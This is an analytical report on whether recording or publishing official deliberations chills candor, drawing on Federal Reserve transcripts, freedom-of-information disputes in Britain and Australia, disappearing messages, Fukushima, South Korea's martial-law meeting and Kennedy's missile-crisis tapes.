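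Both results are less solid than they first appear. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant had occurred. Newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy still appeared to rise by about three per meeting relative to veterans. That estimate was imprecise enough to be due to chance, but it was close to the estimate for the real date. Talk about data, the second sign of preparation, is more convincing because it moved in the opposite direction in the false test. The evidence for conformity depends on the method used. The three-point difference was no longer statistically significant when the program used 70 topics, and the researchers found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used a direct coding of who had disagreed with Greenspan. The fall in newcomers' questions and statements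 is better evidence that they withdrew from the debate.

To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence. They calculated how closely each member's topics at one meeting matched each colleague's topics at the next. They then scored each member, giving more weight to matches with influential colleagues, much as a search engine ranks a web page higher when important pages link to it. They also measured influence within meetings by comparing the discussion of the economy with the policy discussion that followed.

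Newcomers' influence scores rose relative to veterans' after 1993. Between meetings, their influence on the whole committee rose by 0.8% to 5.5%, and their influence on Greenspan by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. If newcomers had become less informative, other members should have taken up their topics less. Hansen and colleagues therefore conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as conformity.

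That conclusion seems too strong. The score measures who raised a topic first, not whether they persuaded anyone. A newcomer who got better at guessing what Greenspan would want to discuss next would appear more influential, although this is closer to conformity than to independent thought. The newcomer's score would also rise if a colleague took up a topic only to reject the newcomer's view of it. Hansen and colleagues caution that their finding does not show that US monetary policy improved.

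### What happened to disagreement

The committee's votes reveal little about how much its members disagreed. According to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the committee's decisions have followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's, although disagreement is common. Meade (2005) therefore read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. She found far more disagreement in the discussions than in the votes. She compares this gap with one at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in the justices' private votes but only 9% in official decisions.

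Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used Meade's data to test whether members became less willing to disagree aloud, and concluded that they did. An earlier version with the same title (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) found the effect both for the current interest rate and for the committee's stated leaning about its next move. This is direct evidence of the loss Greenspan predicted, but it comes from comparing averages before and after 1993. The economy also changed over those years, so members may have had less to disagree about. Hansen and colleagues found no clear difference between newcomers and veterans in the same data, which counts somewhat against career concerns as the cause.

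Members kept giving reasons. Political scientists counted the words in the transcripts that introduce premises and conclusions, and found that publication had no independent effect on how often members used them. This fits with the other evidence, since a member can read out a well-argued speech without asking anyone a question. In the Zurich experiment, too, the damage was to the exchange between members.

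Governors formally dissented far less often after 1993, though the transcripts may have had little to do with it. Governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of these came after 1993, a fall from more than five a year to one every five years (Calomiris and Mamaysky 2020, *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*). Calomiris and Mamaysky believe that governors settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. But the committee already published every member's vote by name before 1993, as Greenspan reminded Congress, so the transcripts did not make dissenting votes more visible. The immediate announcements that began in 1994 may have mattered more, because a split vote would then have become public while markets were still reacting to the decision.

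Private conversations complicate all these studies. Laurence Meyer, a former governor whom Hansen and colleagues quote, recalled that the chairman visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. A governor who said little at the meeting may have already argued the point in private. The regional presidents worked in other cities and were less likely to have such talks, so their behavior is a better guide to the transcripts' effect. When Hansen and colleagues dropped all the governors except Greenspan from the analysis, their main results became stronger.

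This seems to conflict with work by Cannon (2015), which Calomiris and Mamaysky describe. She found that members made fewer but longer comments after 1993, and that governors changed much more than presidents did. But she compared governors with presidents, while Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. Governors as a group could have become quieter while, among presidents, newcomers changed most.

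In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) give the most favorable estimate of how publication affected the quality of advice. They fitted a model to members' recommendations from 1970 to 2008. The model assumes each member has imperfect information about the economy, a personal leaning toward higher or lower rates, and some desire to look competent and unbiased. They agree that disagreement fell on average, but estimate that conformity rose among governors and fell among presidents. They also estimate that publication made a correct recommendation more likely overall, though it helped in recessions and did harm in booms.

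One explanation is that members suppressed their usual leanings to look like impartial experts. A governor who always wanted lower rates, for example, would have had a reason to stop saying so when the evidence pointed the other way. If so, some of the lost disagreement was bias, and the committee was better off without it. This explanation is a useful correction to studies that treat every lost dissent as a loss of candor.

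However, the result depends heavily on a model with only two states of the economy and one right policy for each. The early years of the data are also awkward because, until 1976, members knew that the committee would release a detailed memorandum after five years, so they were not speaking in the secrecy they later took for granted.

### Calls between meetings

These findings come mainly from scheduled meetings, for which members had weeks to prepare. When something urgent happened between meetings, the committee talked by telephone, and Hansen and colleagues left those calls out of their main analysis. The calls had no fixed structure, and many did not concern monetary policy. Greenspan used many of them mostly to pass on information, with less discussion than at a normal meeting. Some of the earlier calls have no transcript, only the planned agenda.

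Hansen and colleagues counted 35 calls between 1989 and 1997, 27 before November 1993 and eight after. Calls that discussed monetary policy fell from 16 to five. The recession of 1990–91 would have given members more to call about in the earlier period, so the drop may not mean that they avoided recorded calls once they knew about the transcripts. To check whether the calls had distorted their findings about meetings, the researchers removed every meeting that followed a call about monetary policy. Some results became less certain, but the overall pattern held, so the calls probably did not distort the findings. This check cannot show how transcription affected the calls themselves.

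An emergency call is probably more like the policy discussion at a scheduled Federal Reserve meeting than the discussion of the economy, because the chairman proposes something and the others respond with little time to prepare. At scheduled meetings, the signs of extra preparation were clearest in the discussion of the economy, where members brought prepared remarks, and the signs of withdrawal and conformity appeared in the improvised policy discussion. If the same pattern holds in a crisis, publishing a transcript would do less good and more harm than it did at ordinary meetings.

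The committee kept recording at least some urgent calls. The Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Conference Call* (1998) lists the participants in a telephone consultation on 15 October 1998. The Washington Times (2007) describes another on 3 January 2001, at which members agreed with Greenspan that they should immediately cut the main interest rate from 6.5% to 6%. They knew by then that outsiders would eventually read the transcript, but they still acted quickly. It is harder to know whether anyone withheld an objection, because the transcript would not show it.

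The published transcripts also give some reason to doubt that members became too cautious to discuss danger. Hansen and colleagues extended their topic analysis to 2009 as an illustration. In 2005, during the housing boom, at least one member talked about financial markets far more than the typical colleague. At the start of the recession that followed, the committee was spending close to its highest recorded share of time on economic risk. This evidence again comes from scheduled meetings, and talking about risk in general is easier than telling the chairman that his plan will fail.

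Transcripts exist from one financial crisis before the change and one after it. During the stock market crash of 1987, members believed nobody outside would read their words, and the committee released those transcripts in 1994. In 2008, members knew their transcripts would be published, which happened in February 2014. Comparing how often members challenged the chairman in the two crises would be more relevant to emergencies than the studies of scheduled meetings are, although the crises were very different and the committee had different chairmen.

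## How discussion moves off the record, and emergencies that left none

Displacement is the movement of talk from recorded channels to unrecorded ones. A rule about recording meetings covers only the meetings, so people who want to talk without a record can use a corridor, a telephone or an app that deletes their messages. At the Federal Reserve, the chairman's visits to governors before each meeting left no transcript.

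Outsiders can't easily tell whether people spoke off the record or said nothing. An adviser who gives a warning by telephone leaves the same sparse record as one who keeps it to herself, although only the second has deprived the group of the warning.

### What British ministers and officials told researchers

Most of the evidence concerns freedom of information laws. In Britain it starts with Hazell's interviews, in which ministers believed in a chilling effect more strongly than officials did. In *Disruptive or beneficial?*, Worthy and Hazell say they looked hard for such an effect and found none.

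They also call the chilling effect a myth and say that the House of Commons Justice Committee found the same when it reviewed the Freedom of Information Act in 2012. But the committee concluded only that it could not say with any certainty whether the Act had caused a chilling effect, according to the conclusions reprinted in the UK Government's *Government Response to the Justice Committee's Report*. Some of the people Hazell's team interviewed had described changes in behavior, and the committee accepted that a real effect would leave little hard evidence. It also pointed out that officials might avoid writing things down because a public inquiry could publish the records. Serious emergencies often lead to inquiries, and repealing the Act would not remove that fear.

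Tony Blair, whose government passed the Act, became its best-known critic. He said it had made people more cautious about recording decisions, and he called himself a "nincompoop" for his part in it. According to the UK Parliament's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2012), he would not appear before the committee and sent written answers only after it had agreed its report. The MPs therefore could not press him for an example.

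Lord O'Donnell, the former head of the civil service, gave an example when he appeared before the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information (2016). As Conservative and Liberal Democrat negotiators prepared to discuss a coalition in 2010, they asked him whether anyone could later request notes that civil servants took in the room. He told them that exemptions existed but depended on a public interest test, and that he could not predict the result. They decided to keep civil servants out of the room, so the talks left no official record.

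This is a clear case of displacement, because the talks went ahead and nothing in O'Donnell's account suggests the negotiators were less frank with each other. It is weaker as evidence against the Act, because party politicians may have had other reasons for wanting officials out of the room. O'Donnell also had not asked lawyers whether an exemption would have covered the notes. He said he would have doubted their answer, since lawyers had assured him before that nobody would ever release things like Cabinet minutes.

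He probably had the Iraq war in mind. The Information Commissioner had ordered the government to release Cabinet minutes about the decision to invade, and Hazell told the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information that some officials he interviewed around that time were preoccupied with the order. Ministers vetoed it, but the veto did not fully restore officials' confidence, because they had seen a regulator order the release of some of the most sensitive minutes in government.

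Lord Burns, who chaired the 2016 Independent Commission on Freedom of Information, had read many of the rulings and struggled to find a release that had done clear damage. O'Donnell conceded that uncertainty about what might be released was more of a problem than what had been released. Christopher Graham, then the Information Commissioner, had told the commission earlier that day that his office protected policy discussions in 83% of central government cases in 2015, up from 69% the year before. He suggested that a junior civil servant might take more notice of senior figures complaining about the law than of the law itself. The UK Government had worried in 2012 that the belief in a chilling effect could perpetuate itself in this way.

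O'Donnell's other example is more relevant to emergencies, and it involves a loss of advice as well as of records. He said ministers were reluctant to commission contingency plans for outcomes they did not want, which he attributed to freedom of information combined with leaks. Jack Straw, a former minister on the panel, replied that he had seen the same reluctance in the late 1990s, before the Act was a serious prospect. O'Donnell accepted that the law had only added to it. Even a small addition could do serious harm, because a government can't write a good plan for a bank run or an epidemic during the first night.

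Courts have disagreed about how much proof of a chilling effect to demand. Knight, a barrister, describes a 2015 case in which a tribunal had criticized the Department for Work and Pensions for offering no concrete evidence that releasing its risk registers would make officials more guarded. On appeal, Judge Jacobs ruled the criticism irrational, because civil servants who are being guarded don't leave a written record of it. Knight objects that one could compare how they worked before and after a disclosure, and notes that another judge had asked for specific evidence of harm that same year. He has a point, since the Canadian archivists made roughly this comparison. But they compared files, which could look complete even if officials had moved some of their talk to the telephone.

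### Signs of avoidance since then

Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, is less reassuring than he and Hazell were in 2016. He now thinks there is some sort of chill among senior politicians, though he still sees none among officials. The officials his team interviewed expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one, and the Act had made them take record-keeping more seriously.

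His best evidence comes from Northern Ireland, where a public inquiry into a scandal over renewable heating subsidies found that people had deliberately not recorded meetings in order to frustrate freedom of information requests. An inquiry with access to witnesses and documents can establish a motive far better than an interviewer, so this finding is stronger evidence than Blair's general complaint. It shows that people sometimes do what O'Donnell feared, but it doesn't show how often.

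Worthy also argues that officials are not hiding decisions, because use of the two exemptions that protect policy discussion has not jumped. This is weak evidence, since departments use exemptions to withhold documents that exist. If officials had stopped writing things down, departments would have less to withhold and might use these exemptions less.

The interviews have a similar weakness. Officials who avoid writing things down have a reason not to admit it, because they are breaking their profession's rules, while ministers who want a weaker law have a reason to exaggerate. The gap between the two groups may partly reflect these incentives, but it may also reflect their work, since ministers' riskiest exchanges are with other politicians and officials' are more often in written advice.

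### Australia and "frank and fearless" advice

Senior officials in Australia have been more willing to admit that their colleagues avoid leaving a written record. Andrew Metcalfe, a former head of the agriculture department, told a conference panel that public servants were giving their frankest advice orally or on Post-it notes to get around the law, according to The Canberra Times' *Public servants are putting their frank and fearless advice on post-it notes*. Browne (2025) quotes Gordon de Brouwer, then the commissioner responsible for standards in the federal public service, as telling senators in October 2025 that officials put less advice in writing after reforms in 2009 made it easier to obtain. Browne works for the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for open government.

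According to Capital Brief's *Burn after reading*, de Brouwer said that officials occasionally gave ministers advice on sticky notes, which then disappeared. One senator told him that this was illegal. De Brouwer said he didn't think the notes themselves were illegal, and another senator replied that failing to keep records was. Browne retold the story in The Point's *Fresh bid for secrecy from some of Australia's most powerful covert operators* without suggesting that this happened only occasionally, and nobody seems to have counted the notes.

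These statements are still fairly good evidence that some discussion moves off the record, because the men were admitting misconduct in their own service. They are poorer evidence of why it moves, since de Brouwer's agency was also supporting a change in the law. The government's Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025 would have required officials, when deciding whether to release advice, to consider whether doing so could prejudice its "frank or timely" provision. The Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a committee's review of the bill, traces the argument to a 2015 report by Peter Shergold, a former head of the public service. He thought the law had left a patchy record of decisions and made ministers more likely to decide on incomplete or poorly argued information.

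De Brouwer's agency added that people now routinely requested papers about decisions still under discussion, and that officials were therefore reluctant to share written material even with other departments. If so, the law was harming the advice as well as the archive, because a department cannot correct an analysis it never receives. Opponents replied that public servants already have a legal duty to give frank advice, and that the bill would hide the work of those who had failed to do so. That duty is a good reason to criticize officials who hold back, but it isn't evidence that they comply.

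Andrew Podger, who once held de Brouwer's job, made a better objection in Pearls and Irritations' *What's constraining 'frank and fearless' advice?*. He noted that neither Shergold's report nor a later review that relied on it contained firm evidence. He also cited Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. If fear of disclosure had kept advice out of the files, officials should have been franker in papers that the public could not obtain. But a royal commission found that the protected papers, including the submission to Cabinet, also lacked proper advice on whether the scheme was legal. Podger thinks pressure from ministers and job insecurity among top officials explain the lack of frank advice better than fear of disclosure does. According to Browne, de Brouwer himself told senators that scandals like Robodebt resulted largely from character,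 leadership and poor decisions.

Robodebt is a single case, and its officials may have been unusually timid. It is still a useful comparison because it separates officials' fear of outside readers from their fear of the minister in the room, which secrecy does not reduce.

The House of Representatives passed the bill on 6 November 2025, but it got no further than a second reading in the Senate. The Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) lists it as "Not Proceeding", and the Senate removed it from its agenda on 5 March 2026. InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) says the government dropped it because of staunch opposition. In the Justice and Equity Centre's *The Albanese Government kills off its own FOI secrecy bill* (2026), campaign groups that opposed the bill say independents, Liberals and Greens had planned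 to vote it down the following week. The bill would also have introduced application fees and let agencies refuse any request that needed more than 40 hours' work, so its failure can't be read as a judgment on frank advice alone.

### Messages that disappear

Messaging apps make it easier to move discussion off the official record, but unlike a conversation in a corridor, a chat creates a detailed record that somebody must keep or destroy. The Institute for Government's *WhatsApp in government* (2022) found that 31% of Treasury staff and 17.6% of Cabinet Office staff had access to WhatsApp on their work phones. These figures come from freedom of information requests, which several departments refused to answer, and exclude personal phones. The think tank notes that ministers have always arrived early for Cabinet to lobby colleagues before the note-takers come in. The apps made this kind of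 politics quicker and brought more people into it.

Reynolds, who ran Boris Johnson's private office, admitted to the Covid inquiry that he had turned on the disappearing-message setting in a group used to send Johnson information. The inquiry could not obtain messages sent in the group after that. He said he may have been worried that colleagues would leak screenshots, according to PoliticsHome, and that most of the information in the group was also in emails.

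If he set his messages to delete themselves to prevent leaks, he chose a poor method. The setting hinders inquiries more than leakers, because a colleague can photograph a message in seconds, long before the timer deletes it, while an inquiry three years later finds nothing.

The loss of Johnson's own messages was more serious. ITV News' *'No 10 chaos as usual'* (2023) reports that many of those from 31 January to 7 June 2020, which includes the decision to order the first lockdown, were "unrecoverable". A barrister for bereaved families called this a "remarkable and unfortunate coincidence" and wanted experts to examine the phone. His suspicion is understandable, but the loss alone does not prove that anyone intended it.

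In other cases the messages themselves show the motive. Worthy quotes Vaughan Gething, a Welsh minister who later became first minister, telling a group that he was deleting its messages because "They can be captured in an FoI". Scotland's national clinical director called deletion a "pre-bed ritual" in a chat, just after someone had mentioned freedom of information. Both remarks survived only because other people's copies of the messages survived. Neither man seems to have been less frank because of the law, since both said what they wanted and then deleted it.

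Politicians including Johnson and Nicola Sturgeon said that they did not use WhatsApp to make decisions. Even if that is true, the discussion before a decision often matters more to later readers than the decision itself, which other documents usually record. The two are also hard to separate when a group is typing quickly. Moving discussion to WhatsApp also made some officials' work worse. One official quoted by the Institute for Government described parallel conversations in which half a team had already discussed something that the other half had not, and said, "You didn't know what time people had taken decisions".

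In the best-known recent example, senior American officials used a group on the messaging app Signal in March 2025 to discuss imminent air strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, had added the editor of The Atlantic by mistake, and had set some of the messages to delete automatically after either one week or four. The magazine published the conversation, including the vice-president's doubts about the timing of the strikes and the times at which Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, expected aircraft to launch.

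In a report that December, the Pentagon's inspector general found that Hegseth had sent sensitive operational information over an unapproved app from his personal phone, which could have endangered pilots. He also found that Hegseth had not kept the messages as federal records rules required. Some messages had already disappeared, so the investigators relied on The Atlantic's copy. The vice-president was frank in the chat, but he believed only colleagues were reading it, and the public can read the exchange only because of Waltz's mistake.

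### Japan in 2011

Emergencies can also go unrecorded for reasons other than fear of who will read the record. The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Prime Minister Naoto Kan and his ministers directed the response through the Nuclear Emergency Response Headquarters. In January 2012 the government admitted that the headquarters had kept no minutes. A government review of 15 bodies that had dealt with the disaster then found that ten had failed to keep minutes.

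Officials blamed the rush of events, which is believable for the first days, but the headquarters kept meeting for months and nobody caught up on the record-keeping. This may be partly because no one person had the job of taking the official note. Each ministry sent people to the meetings, and each could assume that another was doing it.

Officials rebuilt the record from participants' notes and memories and published the result in March 2012. According to this summary, someone warned at the first meeting, a few hours after the tsunami, that a meltdown was possible if the cooling systems failed. Those systems were running on batteries with about eight hours of power. The plant's operator did not confirm a meltdown until May 2011. The summary did not identify the speaker, and anyone trying to learn from the episode would want to know who gave the warning and what the ministers replied. Hindsight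 may also have affected an account put together a year later.

Others handling the same disaster did keep records. The operator had recorded its internal video conferences and released some of the footage in August 2012, although the footage of Kan's heated visit to its offices on 15 March had no sound. The US nuclear regulator had recorded its staff's emergency calls and in February 2012 published more than 3,000 pages of transcripts from the first days. Overwork can explain why nobody in Tokyo wrote minutes, but it is a poor explanation for why nobody made a recording, since that only required pressing a button.

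A Japanese law requiring officials to document how the government reached decisions took effect on 1 April 2011, three weeks after the earthquake, but the headquarters went on meeting without minutes. In June 2012 the government therefore added rules for what it called "historic emergencies". A body that makes decisions must record who attended and who said what, while a body that only shares information or advice can keep a simpler account of its activities.

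The first real test came in March 2020, when the cabinet designated Covid-19 a historic emergency. The government treated its panel of medical experts as a body that did not make decisions, and published summaries without attributing remarks to speakers. This caused a public argument because the panel's advice was shaping national policy. Sturgeon gave much the same reason for not minuting her Gold Command meetings, and a rule that applies only to decision-making bodies gives officials a reason to make this claim.

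### South Korea on the night of martial law

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, and parliament voted it down within hours. The constitution requires the cabinet to deliberate before martial law is declared. Yoon had summoned only some of his ministers, and the meeting lasted about five minutes once enough had arrived for a quorum. No proper minutes exist. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, finding, among other things, that the meeting did not amount to real deliberation.

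The missing minutes left investigators with the ministers' own accounts, which conflicted and were often self-serving. Han Duck-soo, the prime minister, had said he did not remember receiving documents about martial law that night. At his trial in October 2025, prosecutors played security camera footage from the presidential office that showed him holding papers and going through them with another minister after most of the others had left. In January 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to 23 years in prison for his part in an insurrection and for offenses that included perjury. In February the same court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading the insurrection. Both rulings came from a trial court and could be appealed.

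The footage had no sound, so it could show who held a document and how long two men talked, but not whether a minister had objected. Several ministers said they had opposed the plan. For any who had, a proper minute would have been the best defense, and the lack of one put them at risk.

Candor is a poor excuse in this case, because there was so little discussion to protect. Yoon's circle also tried to supply the missing paperwork afterwards. An aide drew up a proclamation that Yoon, Han and the defense minister signed as though before martial law began, and it was later destroyed at Han's request. A false record made after the event is worse than none, which is one reason to value timestamped records that nobody can change undetected.

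### Comparing the remedies

The usual remedy is a legal duty to document. Japan's experience suggests that a general duty does little in an emergency unless a particular person has to carry it out. Australia's experience suggests that a duty can also be too vague. Podger had advised the Robodebt commission that the requirement to create written records should be explicit, and the commission agreed. But the public service commissioner's office issued guidance instead of a binding legal direction, which disappointed Podger (Pearls and Irritations). His disappointment is easy to understand, given that in the Senate exchange about sticky notes, senators had to tell the official in charge of standards that failing to keep records was illegal.

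The best sign that a duty to keep records can work is that British officials told Worthy's team they expected more trouble for having no record than for having one. This is self-reported and concerns ordinary work. Still, it points to the incentive that matters, which is how officials weigh the risk of writing something down against the risk of not doing so. If nobody enforces the duty, the second risk is close to zero.

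Britain's Freedom of Information Act makes it an offense to destroy or alter information to prevent its disclosure. By 2012 nobody had been prosecuted, although the Information Commissioner's office had seen evidence of offenses. Prosecutors had only six months from the offense to act, and a concealed deletion can easily stay hidden for longer. The UK Government agreed to consider counting the six months from when the commissioner learned of the offense, but rejected MPs' call for fines above £5,000. Even if well enforced, such a penalty could on its own move more discussion off the record, because it punishes people for deleting a message but not for telephoning instead.

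Rules on messaging range from bans to a duty to copy messages into an official system. US law requires officials who use a personal account for government business to copy or forward the message to an official account within 20 days. The Signal chat shows that any such rule is weak when messages delete themselves sooner. In Britain, the environment department and the tax authority did not permit WhatsApp for government business. The Institute for Government opposed bans, arguing that officials would turn to their personal phones, where records are even harder to find. It preferred the business department's approach, under which a chat group has an administrator who moves the conversation elsewhere if it approaches a substantive decision.

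That sounds sensible, but the think tank does not measure whether it works, and rules alone are clearly not enough. The Cabinet Office told the think tank that it had both guidance and staff responsible for proper use of the apps. Yet when a journalist asked the department for WhatsApp messages about the refurbishment of the prime minister's flat, it said it held none. An Electoral Commission investigation later revealed messages between Johnson and the donor overseeing the work.

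Making the official channel easier to use addresses a different cause. Much of the discussion on WhatsApp happened there because the app was quick. A former minister told the Institute for Government that officials had requested a political adviser's opinion through the proper route, but the answer came only when the minister messaged the adviser directly. No penalty would have made the proper route faster. An emergency group could instead have an approved chat that saves everything automatically, or a person in the room whose only task is to keep a decision log. Hardly anyone has tested how these ideas affect records, but they might have prevented a failure like the one in Tokyo, which seems to have had less to do with fear of who would read the notes than with having nobody to take them.

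None of this would reassure people who fear that others will read what they write. Stronger secrecy is the obvious thing to offer them, but it can be abused. Hazell warned the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information that where a country gives Cabinet papers absolute protection, officials have sometimes attached other documents to them to keep those documents secret.

O'Donnell suggested something narrower when the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information questioned him about risk registers. A register would stay closed for a long time, but there would be a strong case for releasing it if a disaster occurred that was listed in it or should have been. Officials could then list frightening possibilities without seeing each one in a newspaper, but would have to answer for a disaster they had overlooked. Straw objected that this still left plenty of uncertainty for the person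 compiling the register. O'Donnell agreed, but thought it was a lot less than officials already faced. The proposal would suit contingency plans better than minutes of emergency meetings, because the disaster that would justify release has already happened by the time the group meets.

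## Two recorded emergencies: the Cuban missile crisis and Three Mile Island

In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers spent nearly two weeks working out how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and most of them did not know he was taping them. In March 1979, the five members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) discussed whether to evacuate the area around a damaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, knowing that they were being recorded. The commissioners mostly sound no more guarded than Kennedy's advisers. This is some evidence against the idea that open recording badly damages candor in an emergency, but the two groups differed in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

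### Kennedy's hidden microphones

In the summer of 1962, Kennedy asked Robert Bouck, a Secret Service agent, to hide recording equipment in the White House. *Preface, The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2016) describes the system. Bouck put two microphones behind drapes in the Cabinet Room and connected them to a tape recorder in the basement. Kennedy turned them on with a switch at his place at the table, and anyone who noticed would have thought he was pressing a buzzer. Bouck hid two more microphones in the Oval Office, one in Kennedy's desk and one in a coffee table, and Kennedy could also record telephone calls. The system did not start automatically, so the tapes contain only what he chose and remembered to record.

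Very few people knew about the taping. Bouck's assistant did, and so did the president's secretary, Evelyn Lincoln, who often made sure the microphones were off when the president forgot to turn them off. Kenneth O'Donnell, the aide who ran his schedule, seems to have known too. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, certainly knew by some point in 1963, but it isn't clear whether he knew during the crisis. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel, was astonished when he found out years later.

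Sorensen belonged to the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, the group that advised Kennedy during the crisis. Its members knew that officials wrote minutes of some of their meetings, but they did not expect anyone to have their exact words.

After Kennedy's assassination in 1963, his family treated the tapes as its own property, and Robert Kennedy took charge of them. They ended up in a safe at a federal depository in Massachusetts, and only the Kennedys and their staff had the combination. The family did not publicly admit that the tapes existed until 1973. In 1975, the archivists at the Kennedy Library received about 248 hours of meetings and 12 hours of telephone calls. According to *The Kennedy Tapes* (Stern, 2000), a review of the first complete transcripts, the library declassified the 22 hours from the missile crisis between 1983 and 1997, finishing about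 35 years after the crisis.

### Robert Kennedy's memoir and the tapes

Robert Kennedy drafted *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the crisis, in 1967, while he controlled the tapes. Naftali and Zelikow say he used the transcripts his staff had made and almost certainly also listened to recordings. Nearly all the passages that refer to "diaries" seem to come from the tapes. He could therefore check his memory against recordings that his readers had no access to. The book came out in 1969, the year after his assassination, and has never gone out of print.

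Sheldon Stern, the Kennedy Library's historian from 1977 to 1999, was by his own account the first person outside ExComm to hear the missile crisis tapes. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he lists places where they contradict Robert Kennedy's book, several of them about Kennedy's own position. Kennedy wrote that he had supported a naval blockade of Cuba, the milder of the main options, but on the tapes from the first day, 16 October, he argues for a full invasion, and he was still pressing for one after 18 October. His last words on the tapes include "I'd like to take Cuba back."

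Robert Kennedy's biographer Arthur Schlesinger called him a dove from the start, and quoted his warning on the first day that bombing the missile sites would "kill an awful lot of people". Schlesinger had found the quotation in Kennedy's private papers. In context, Kennedy was arguing that bombing was too weak a response and that the United States should invade. The historian Sheldon Stern does not blame Schlesinger, who wrote while the tapes were still closed.

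*Thirteen Days* also says that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, frequently could not attend the meetings. This is an odd mistake, because its author, Robert Kennedy, had the tapes, and Stern counted Rusk at 19 of the 20 meetings that President Kennedy recorded. Stern also says Rusk was the only participant who openly challenged Robert Kennedy's aggressive proposals.

The most consequential error concerns how the crisis ended. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to withdraw his missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that it also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In the book, Robert Kennedy suggests answering the first message and ignoring the second. According to Stern's account of the tapes in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, the president doubted that this would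 work, because Khrushchev could hardly retreat from a public demand, and he agreed only grudgingly to try it. He was willing to trade the missiles in Turkey, and he did so secretly, although nearly all his advisers, including his brother, opposed it.

Other people repeated the false version because the administration had spread it. On 28 October the president telephoned his three living predecessors, Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover, and told them that Khrushchev had dropped the demand about Turkey. Sorensen, who edited *Thirteen Days* for publication, admitted in 1989 that he had cut its explicit account of the deal.

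In 2019 the historian Matthew Hayes defended Robert Kennedy, arguing that he talked about invasion to make sure the group considered every option, and that he helped win others over to the blockade. Stern replied in History News Network by quoting another remark from the first day, which is hard to read as devil's advocacy. Kennedy suggested that the United States could create a pretext for war: "sink the Maine again or something". The Maine was an American warship whose sinking in 1898 helped start a war with Spain.

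But Stern goes too far when he says the tapes irrefutably show that Robert Kennedy was a hawk from the first day to the thirteenth. The advisers also met without the president, and nobody taped those meetings. Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, took notes at one of them on 19 October. They record Robert Kennedy saying that a surprise attack was not in the American tradition and that the Soviets should have room to pull back. These ordinary minutes are some of the best evidence in his favor. Stern himself accepts that Robert Kennedy briefly and reluctantly supported the blockade.

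### Missing meetings and misheard words

The president also did not record the meeting that settled the crisis. On the evening of 27 October he called seven ExComm members together for about 20 minutes. Rusk suggested telling the Soviets that they must keep the trade secret, the president agreed, and everyone else gave way. Nobody knows whether the president forgot to turn on the recorder or wanted no record of the deal.

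Some tapes from other months are missing or damaged. Naftali and Zelikow report that one from August 1962 is blank and that several boxes from June 1963 arrived at the library empty. Three reels arrived in separate segments. Two of these concern intelligence, and the conversations may have covered plots to kill Fidel Castro. A former archivist suggests an innocent explanation for the segments. The Secret Service may have joined partly used reels to save tape. Naftali and Zelikow think any tampering was crude and limited, because the Secret Service had numbered the reels and a missing one would be noticed. Nobody numbered the telephone recordings when they were made, so nobody can tell how many are missing. Other record-keepers could easily number their recordings to make removals detectable.

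The surviving tapes are hard to hear. Ernest May and Philip Zelikow, who published complete transcripts of the crisis meetings in 1997, hired court reporters and used noise-reduction software, but could still only partly understand some passages after a dozen replays. When Stern checked their book against the tapes, he found errors in every transcript he sampled. The president calls nuclear war "the final failure", which the book transcribes as "the prime failure". When he discusses having a "conversation" with the Soviets about Cuba, the book has "compensation", a far more provocative idea. The book also omits both times Rusk tells him that he expects the other American states to vote for action against Cuba.

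May and Zelikow had warned that their text was imperfect and promised to correct it. The fourth printing fixed three of the mistakes without telling readers which ones. An improved edition followed in 2001, and according to Stern the editors accepted that it had replaced the first. Most of Stern's examples would not change anyone's view of what each participant wanted. The lost assurances from Rusk are more serious, because they change what a reader thinks the president knew when he chose the blockade.

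Stern and another historian, Max Holland, argued in 2005 that whoever transcribes a tape is partly creating a new source, since even a "verbatim" transcript involves judgment. Stern quotes the argument in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*. It is a good reason to keep the tape after transcribing it, because nobody could have caught these mistakes without it.

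### What the tapes say about candor

Stern writes in History News Network that ExComm's members talked freely without regard for rank and repeatedly disagreed with the president, at times almost rudely. At a separate meeting with the military chiefs, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told Kennedy that failing to invade would be almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. "You're in a pretty bad fix," LeMay said, and Kennedy answered, "You're in with me."

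It is much harder to show that they were frank because they didn't know about the tape. Nobody has a recording of the same men discussing the missiles when they knew they were being taped. LeMay was famously blunt and might have said the same thing anyway.

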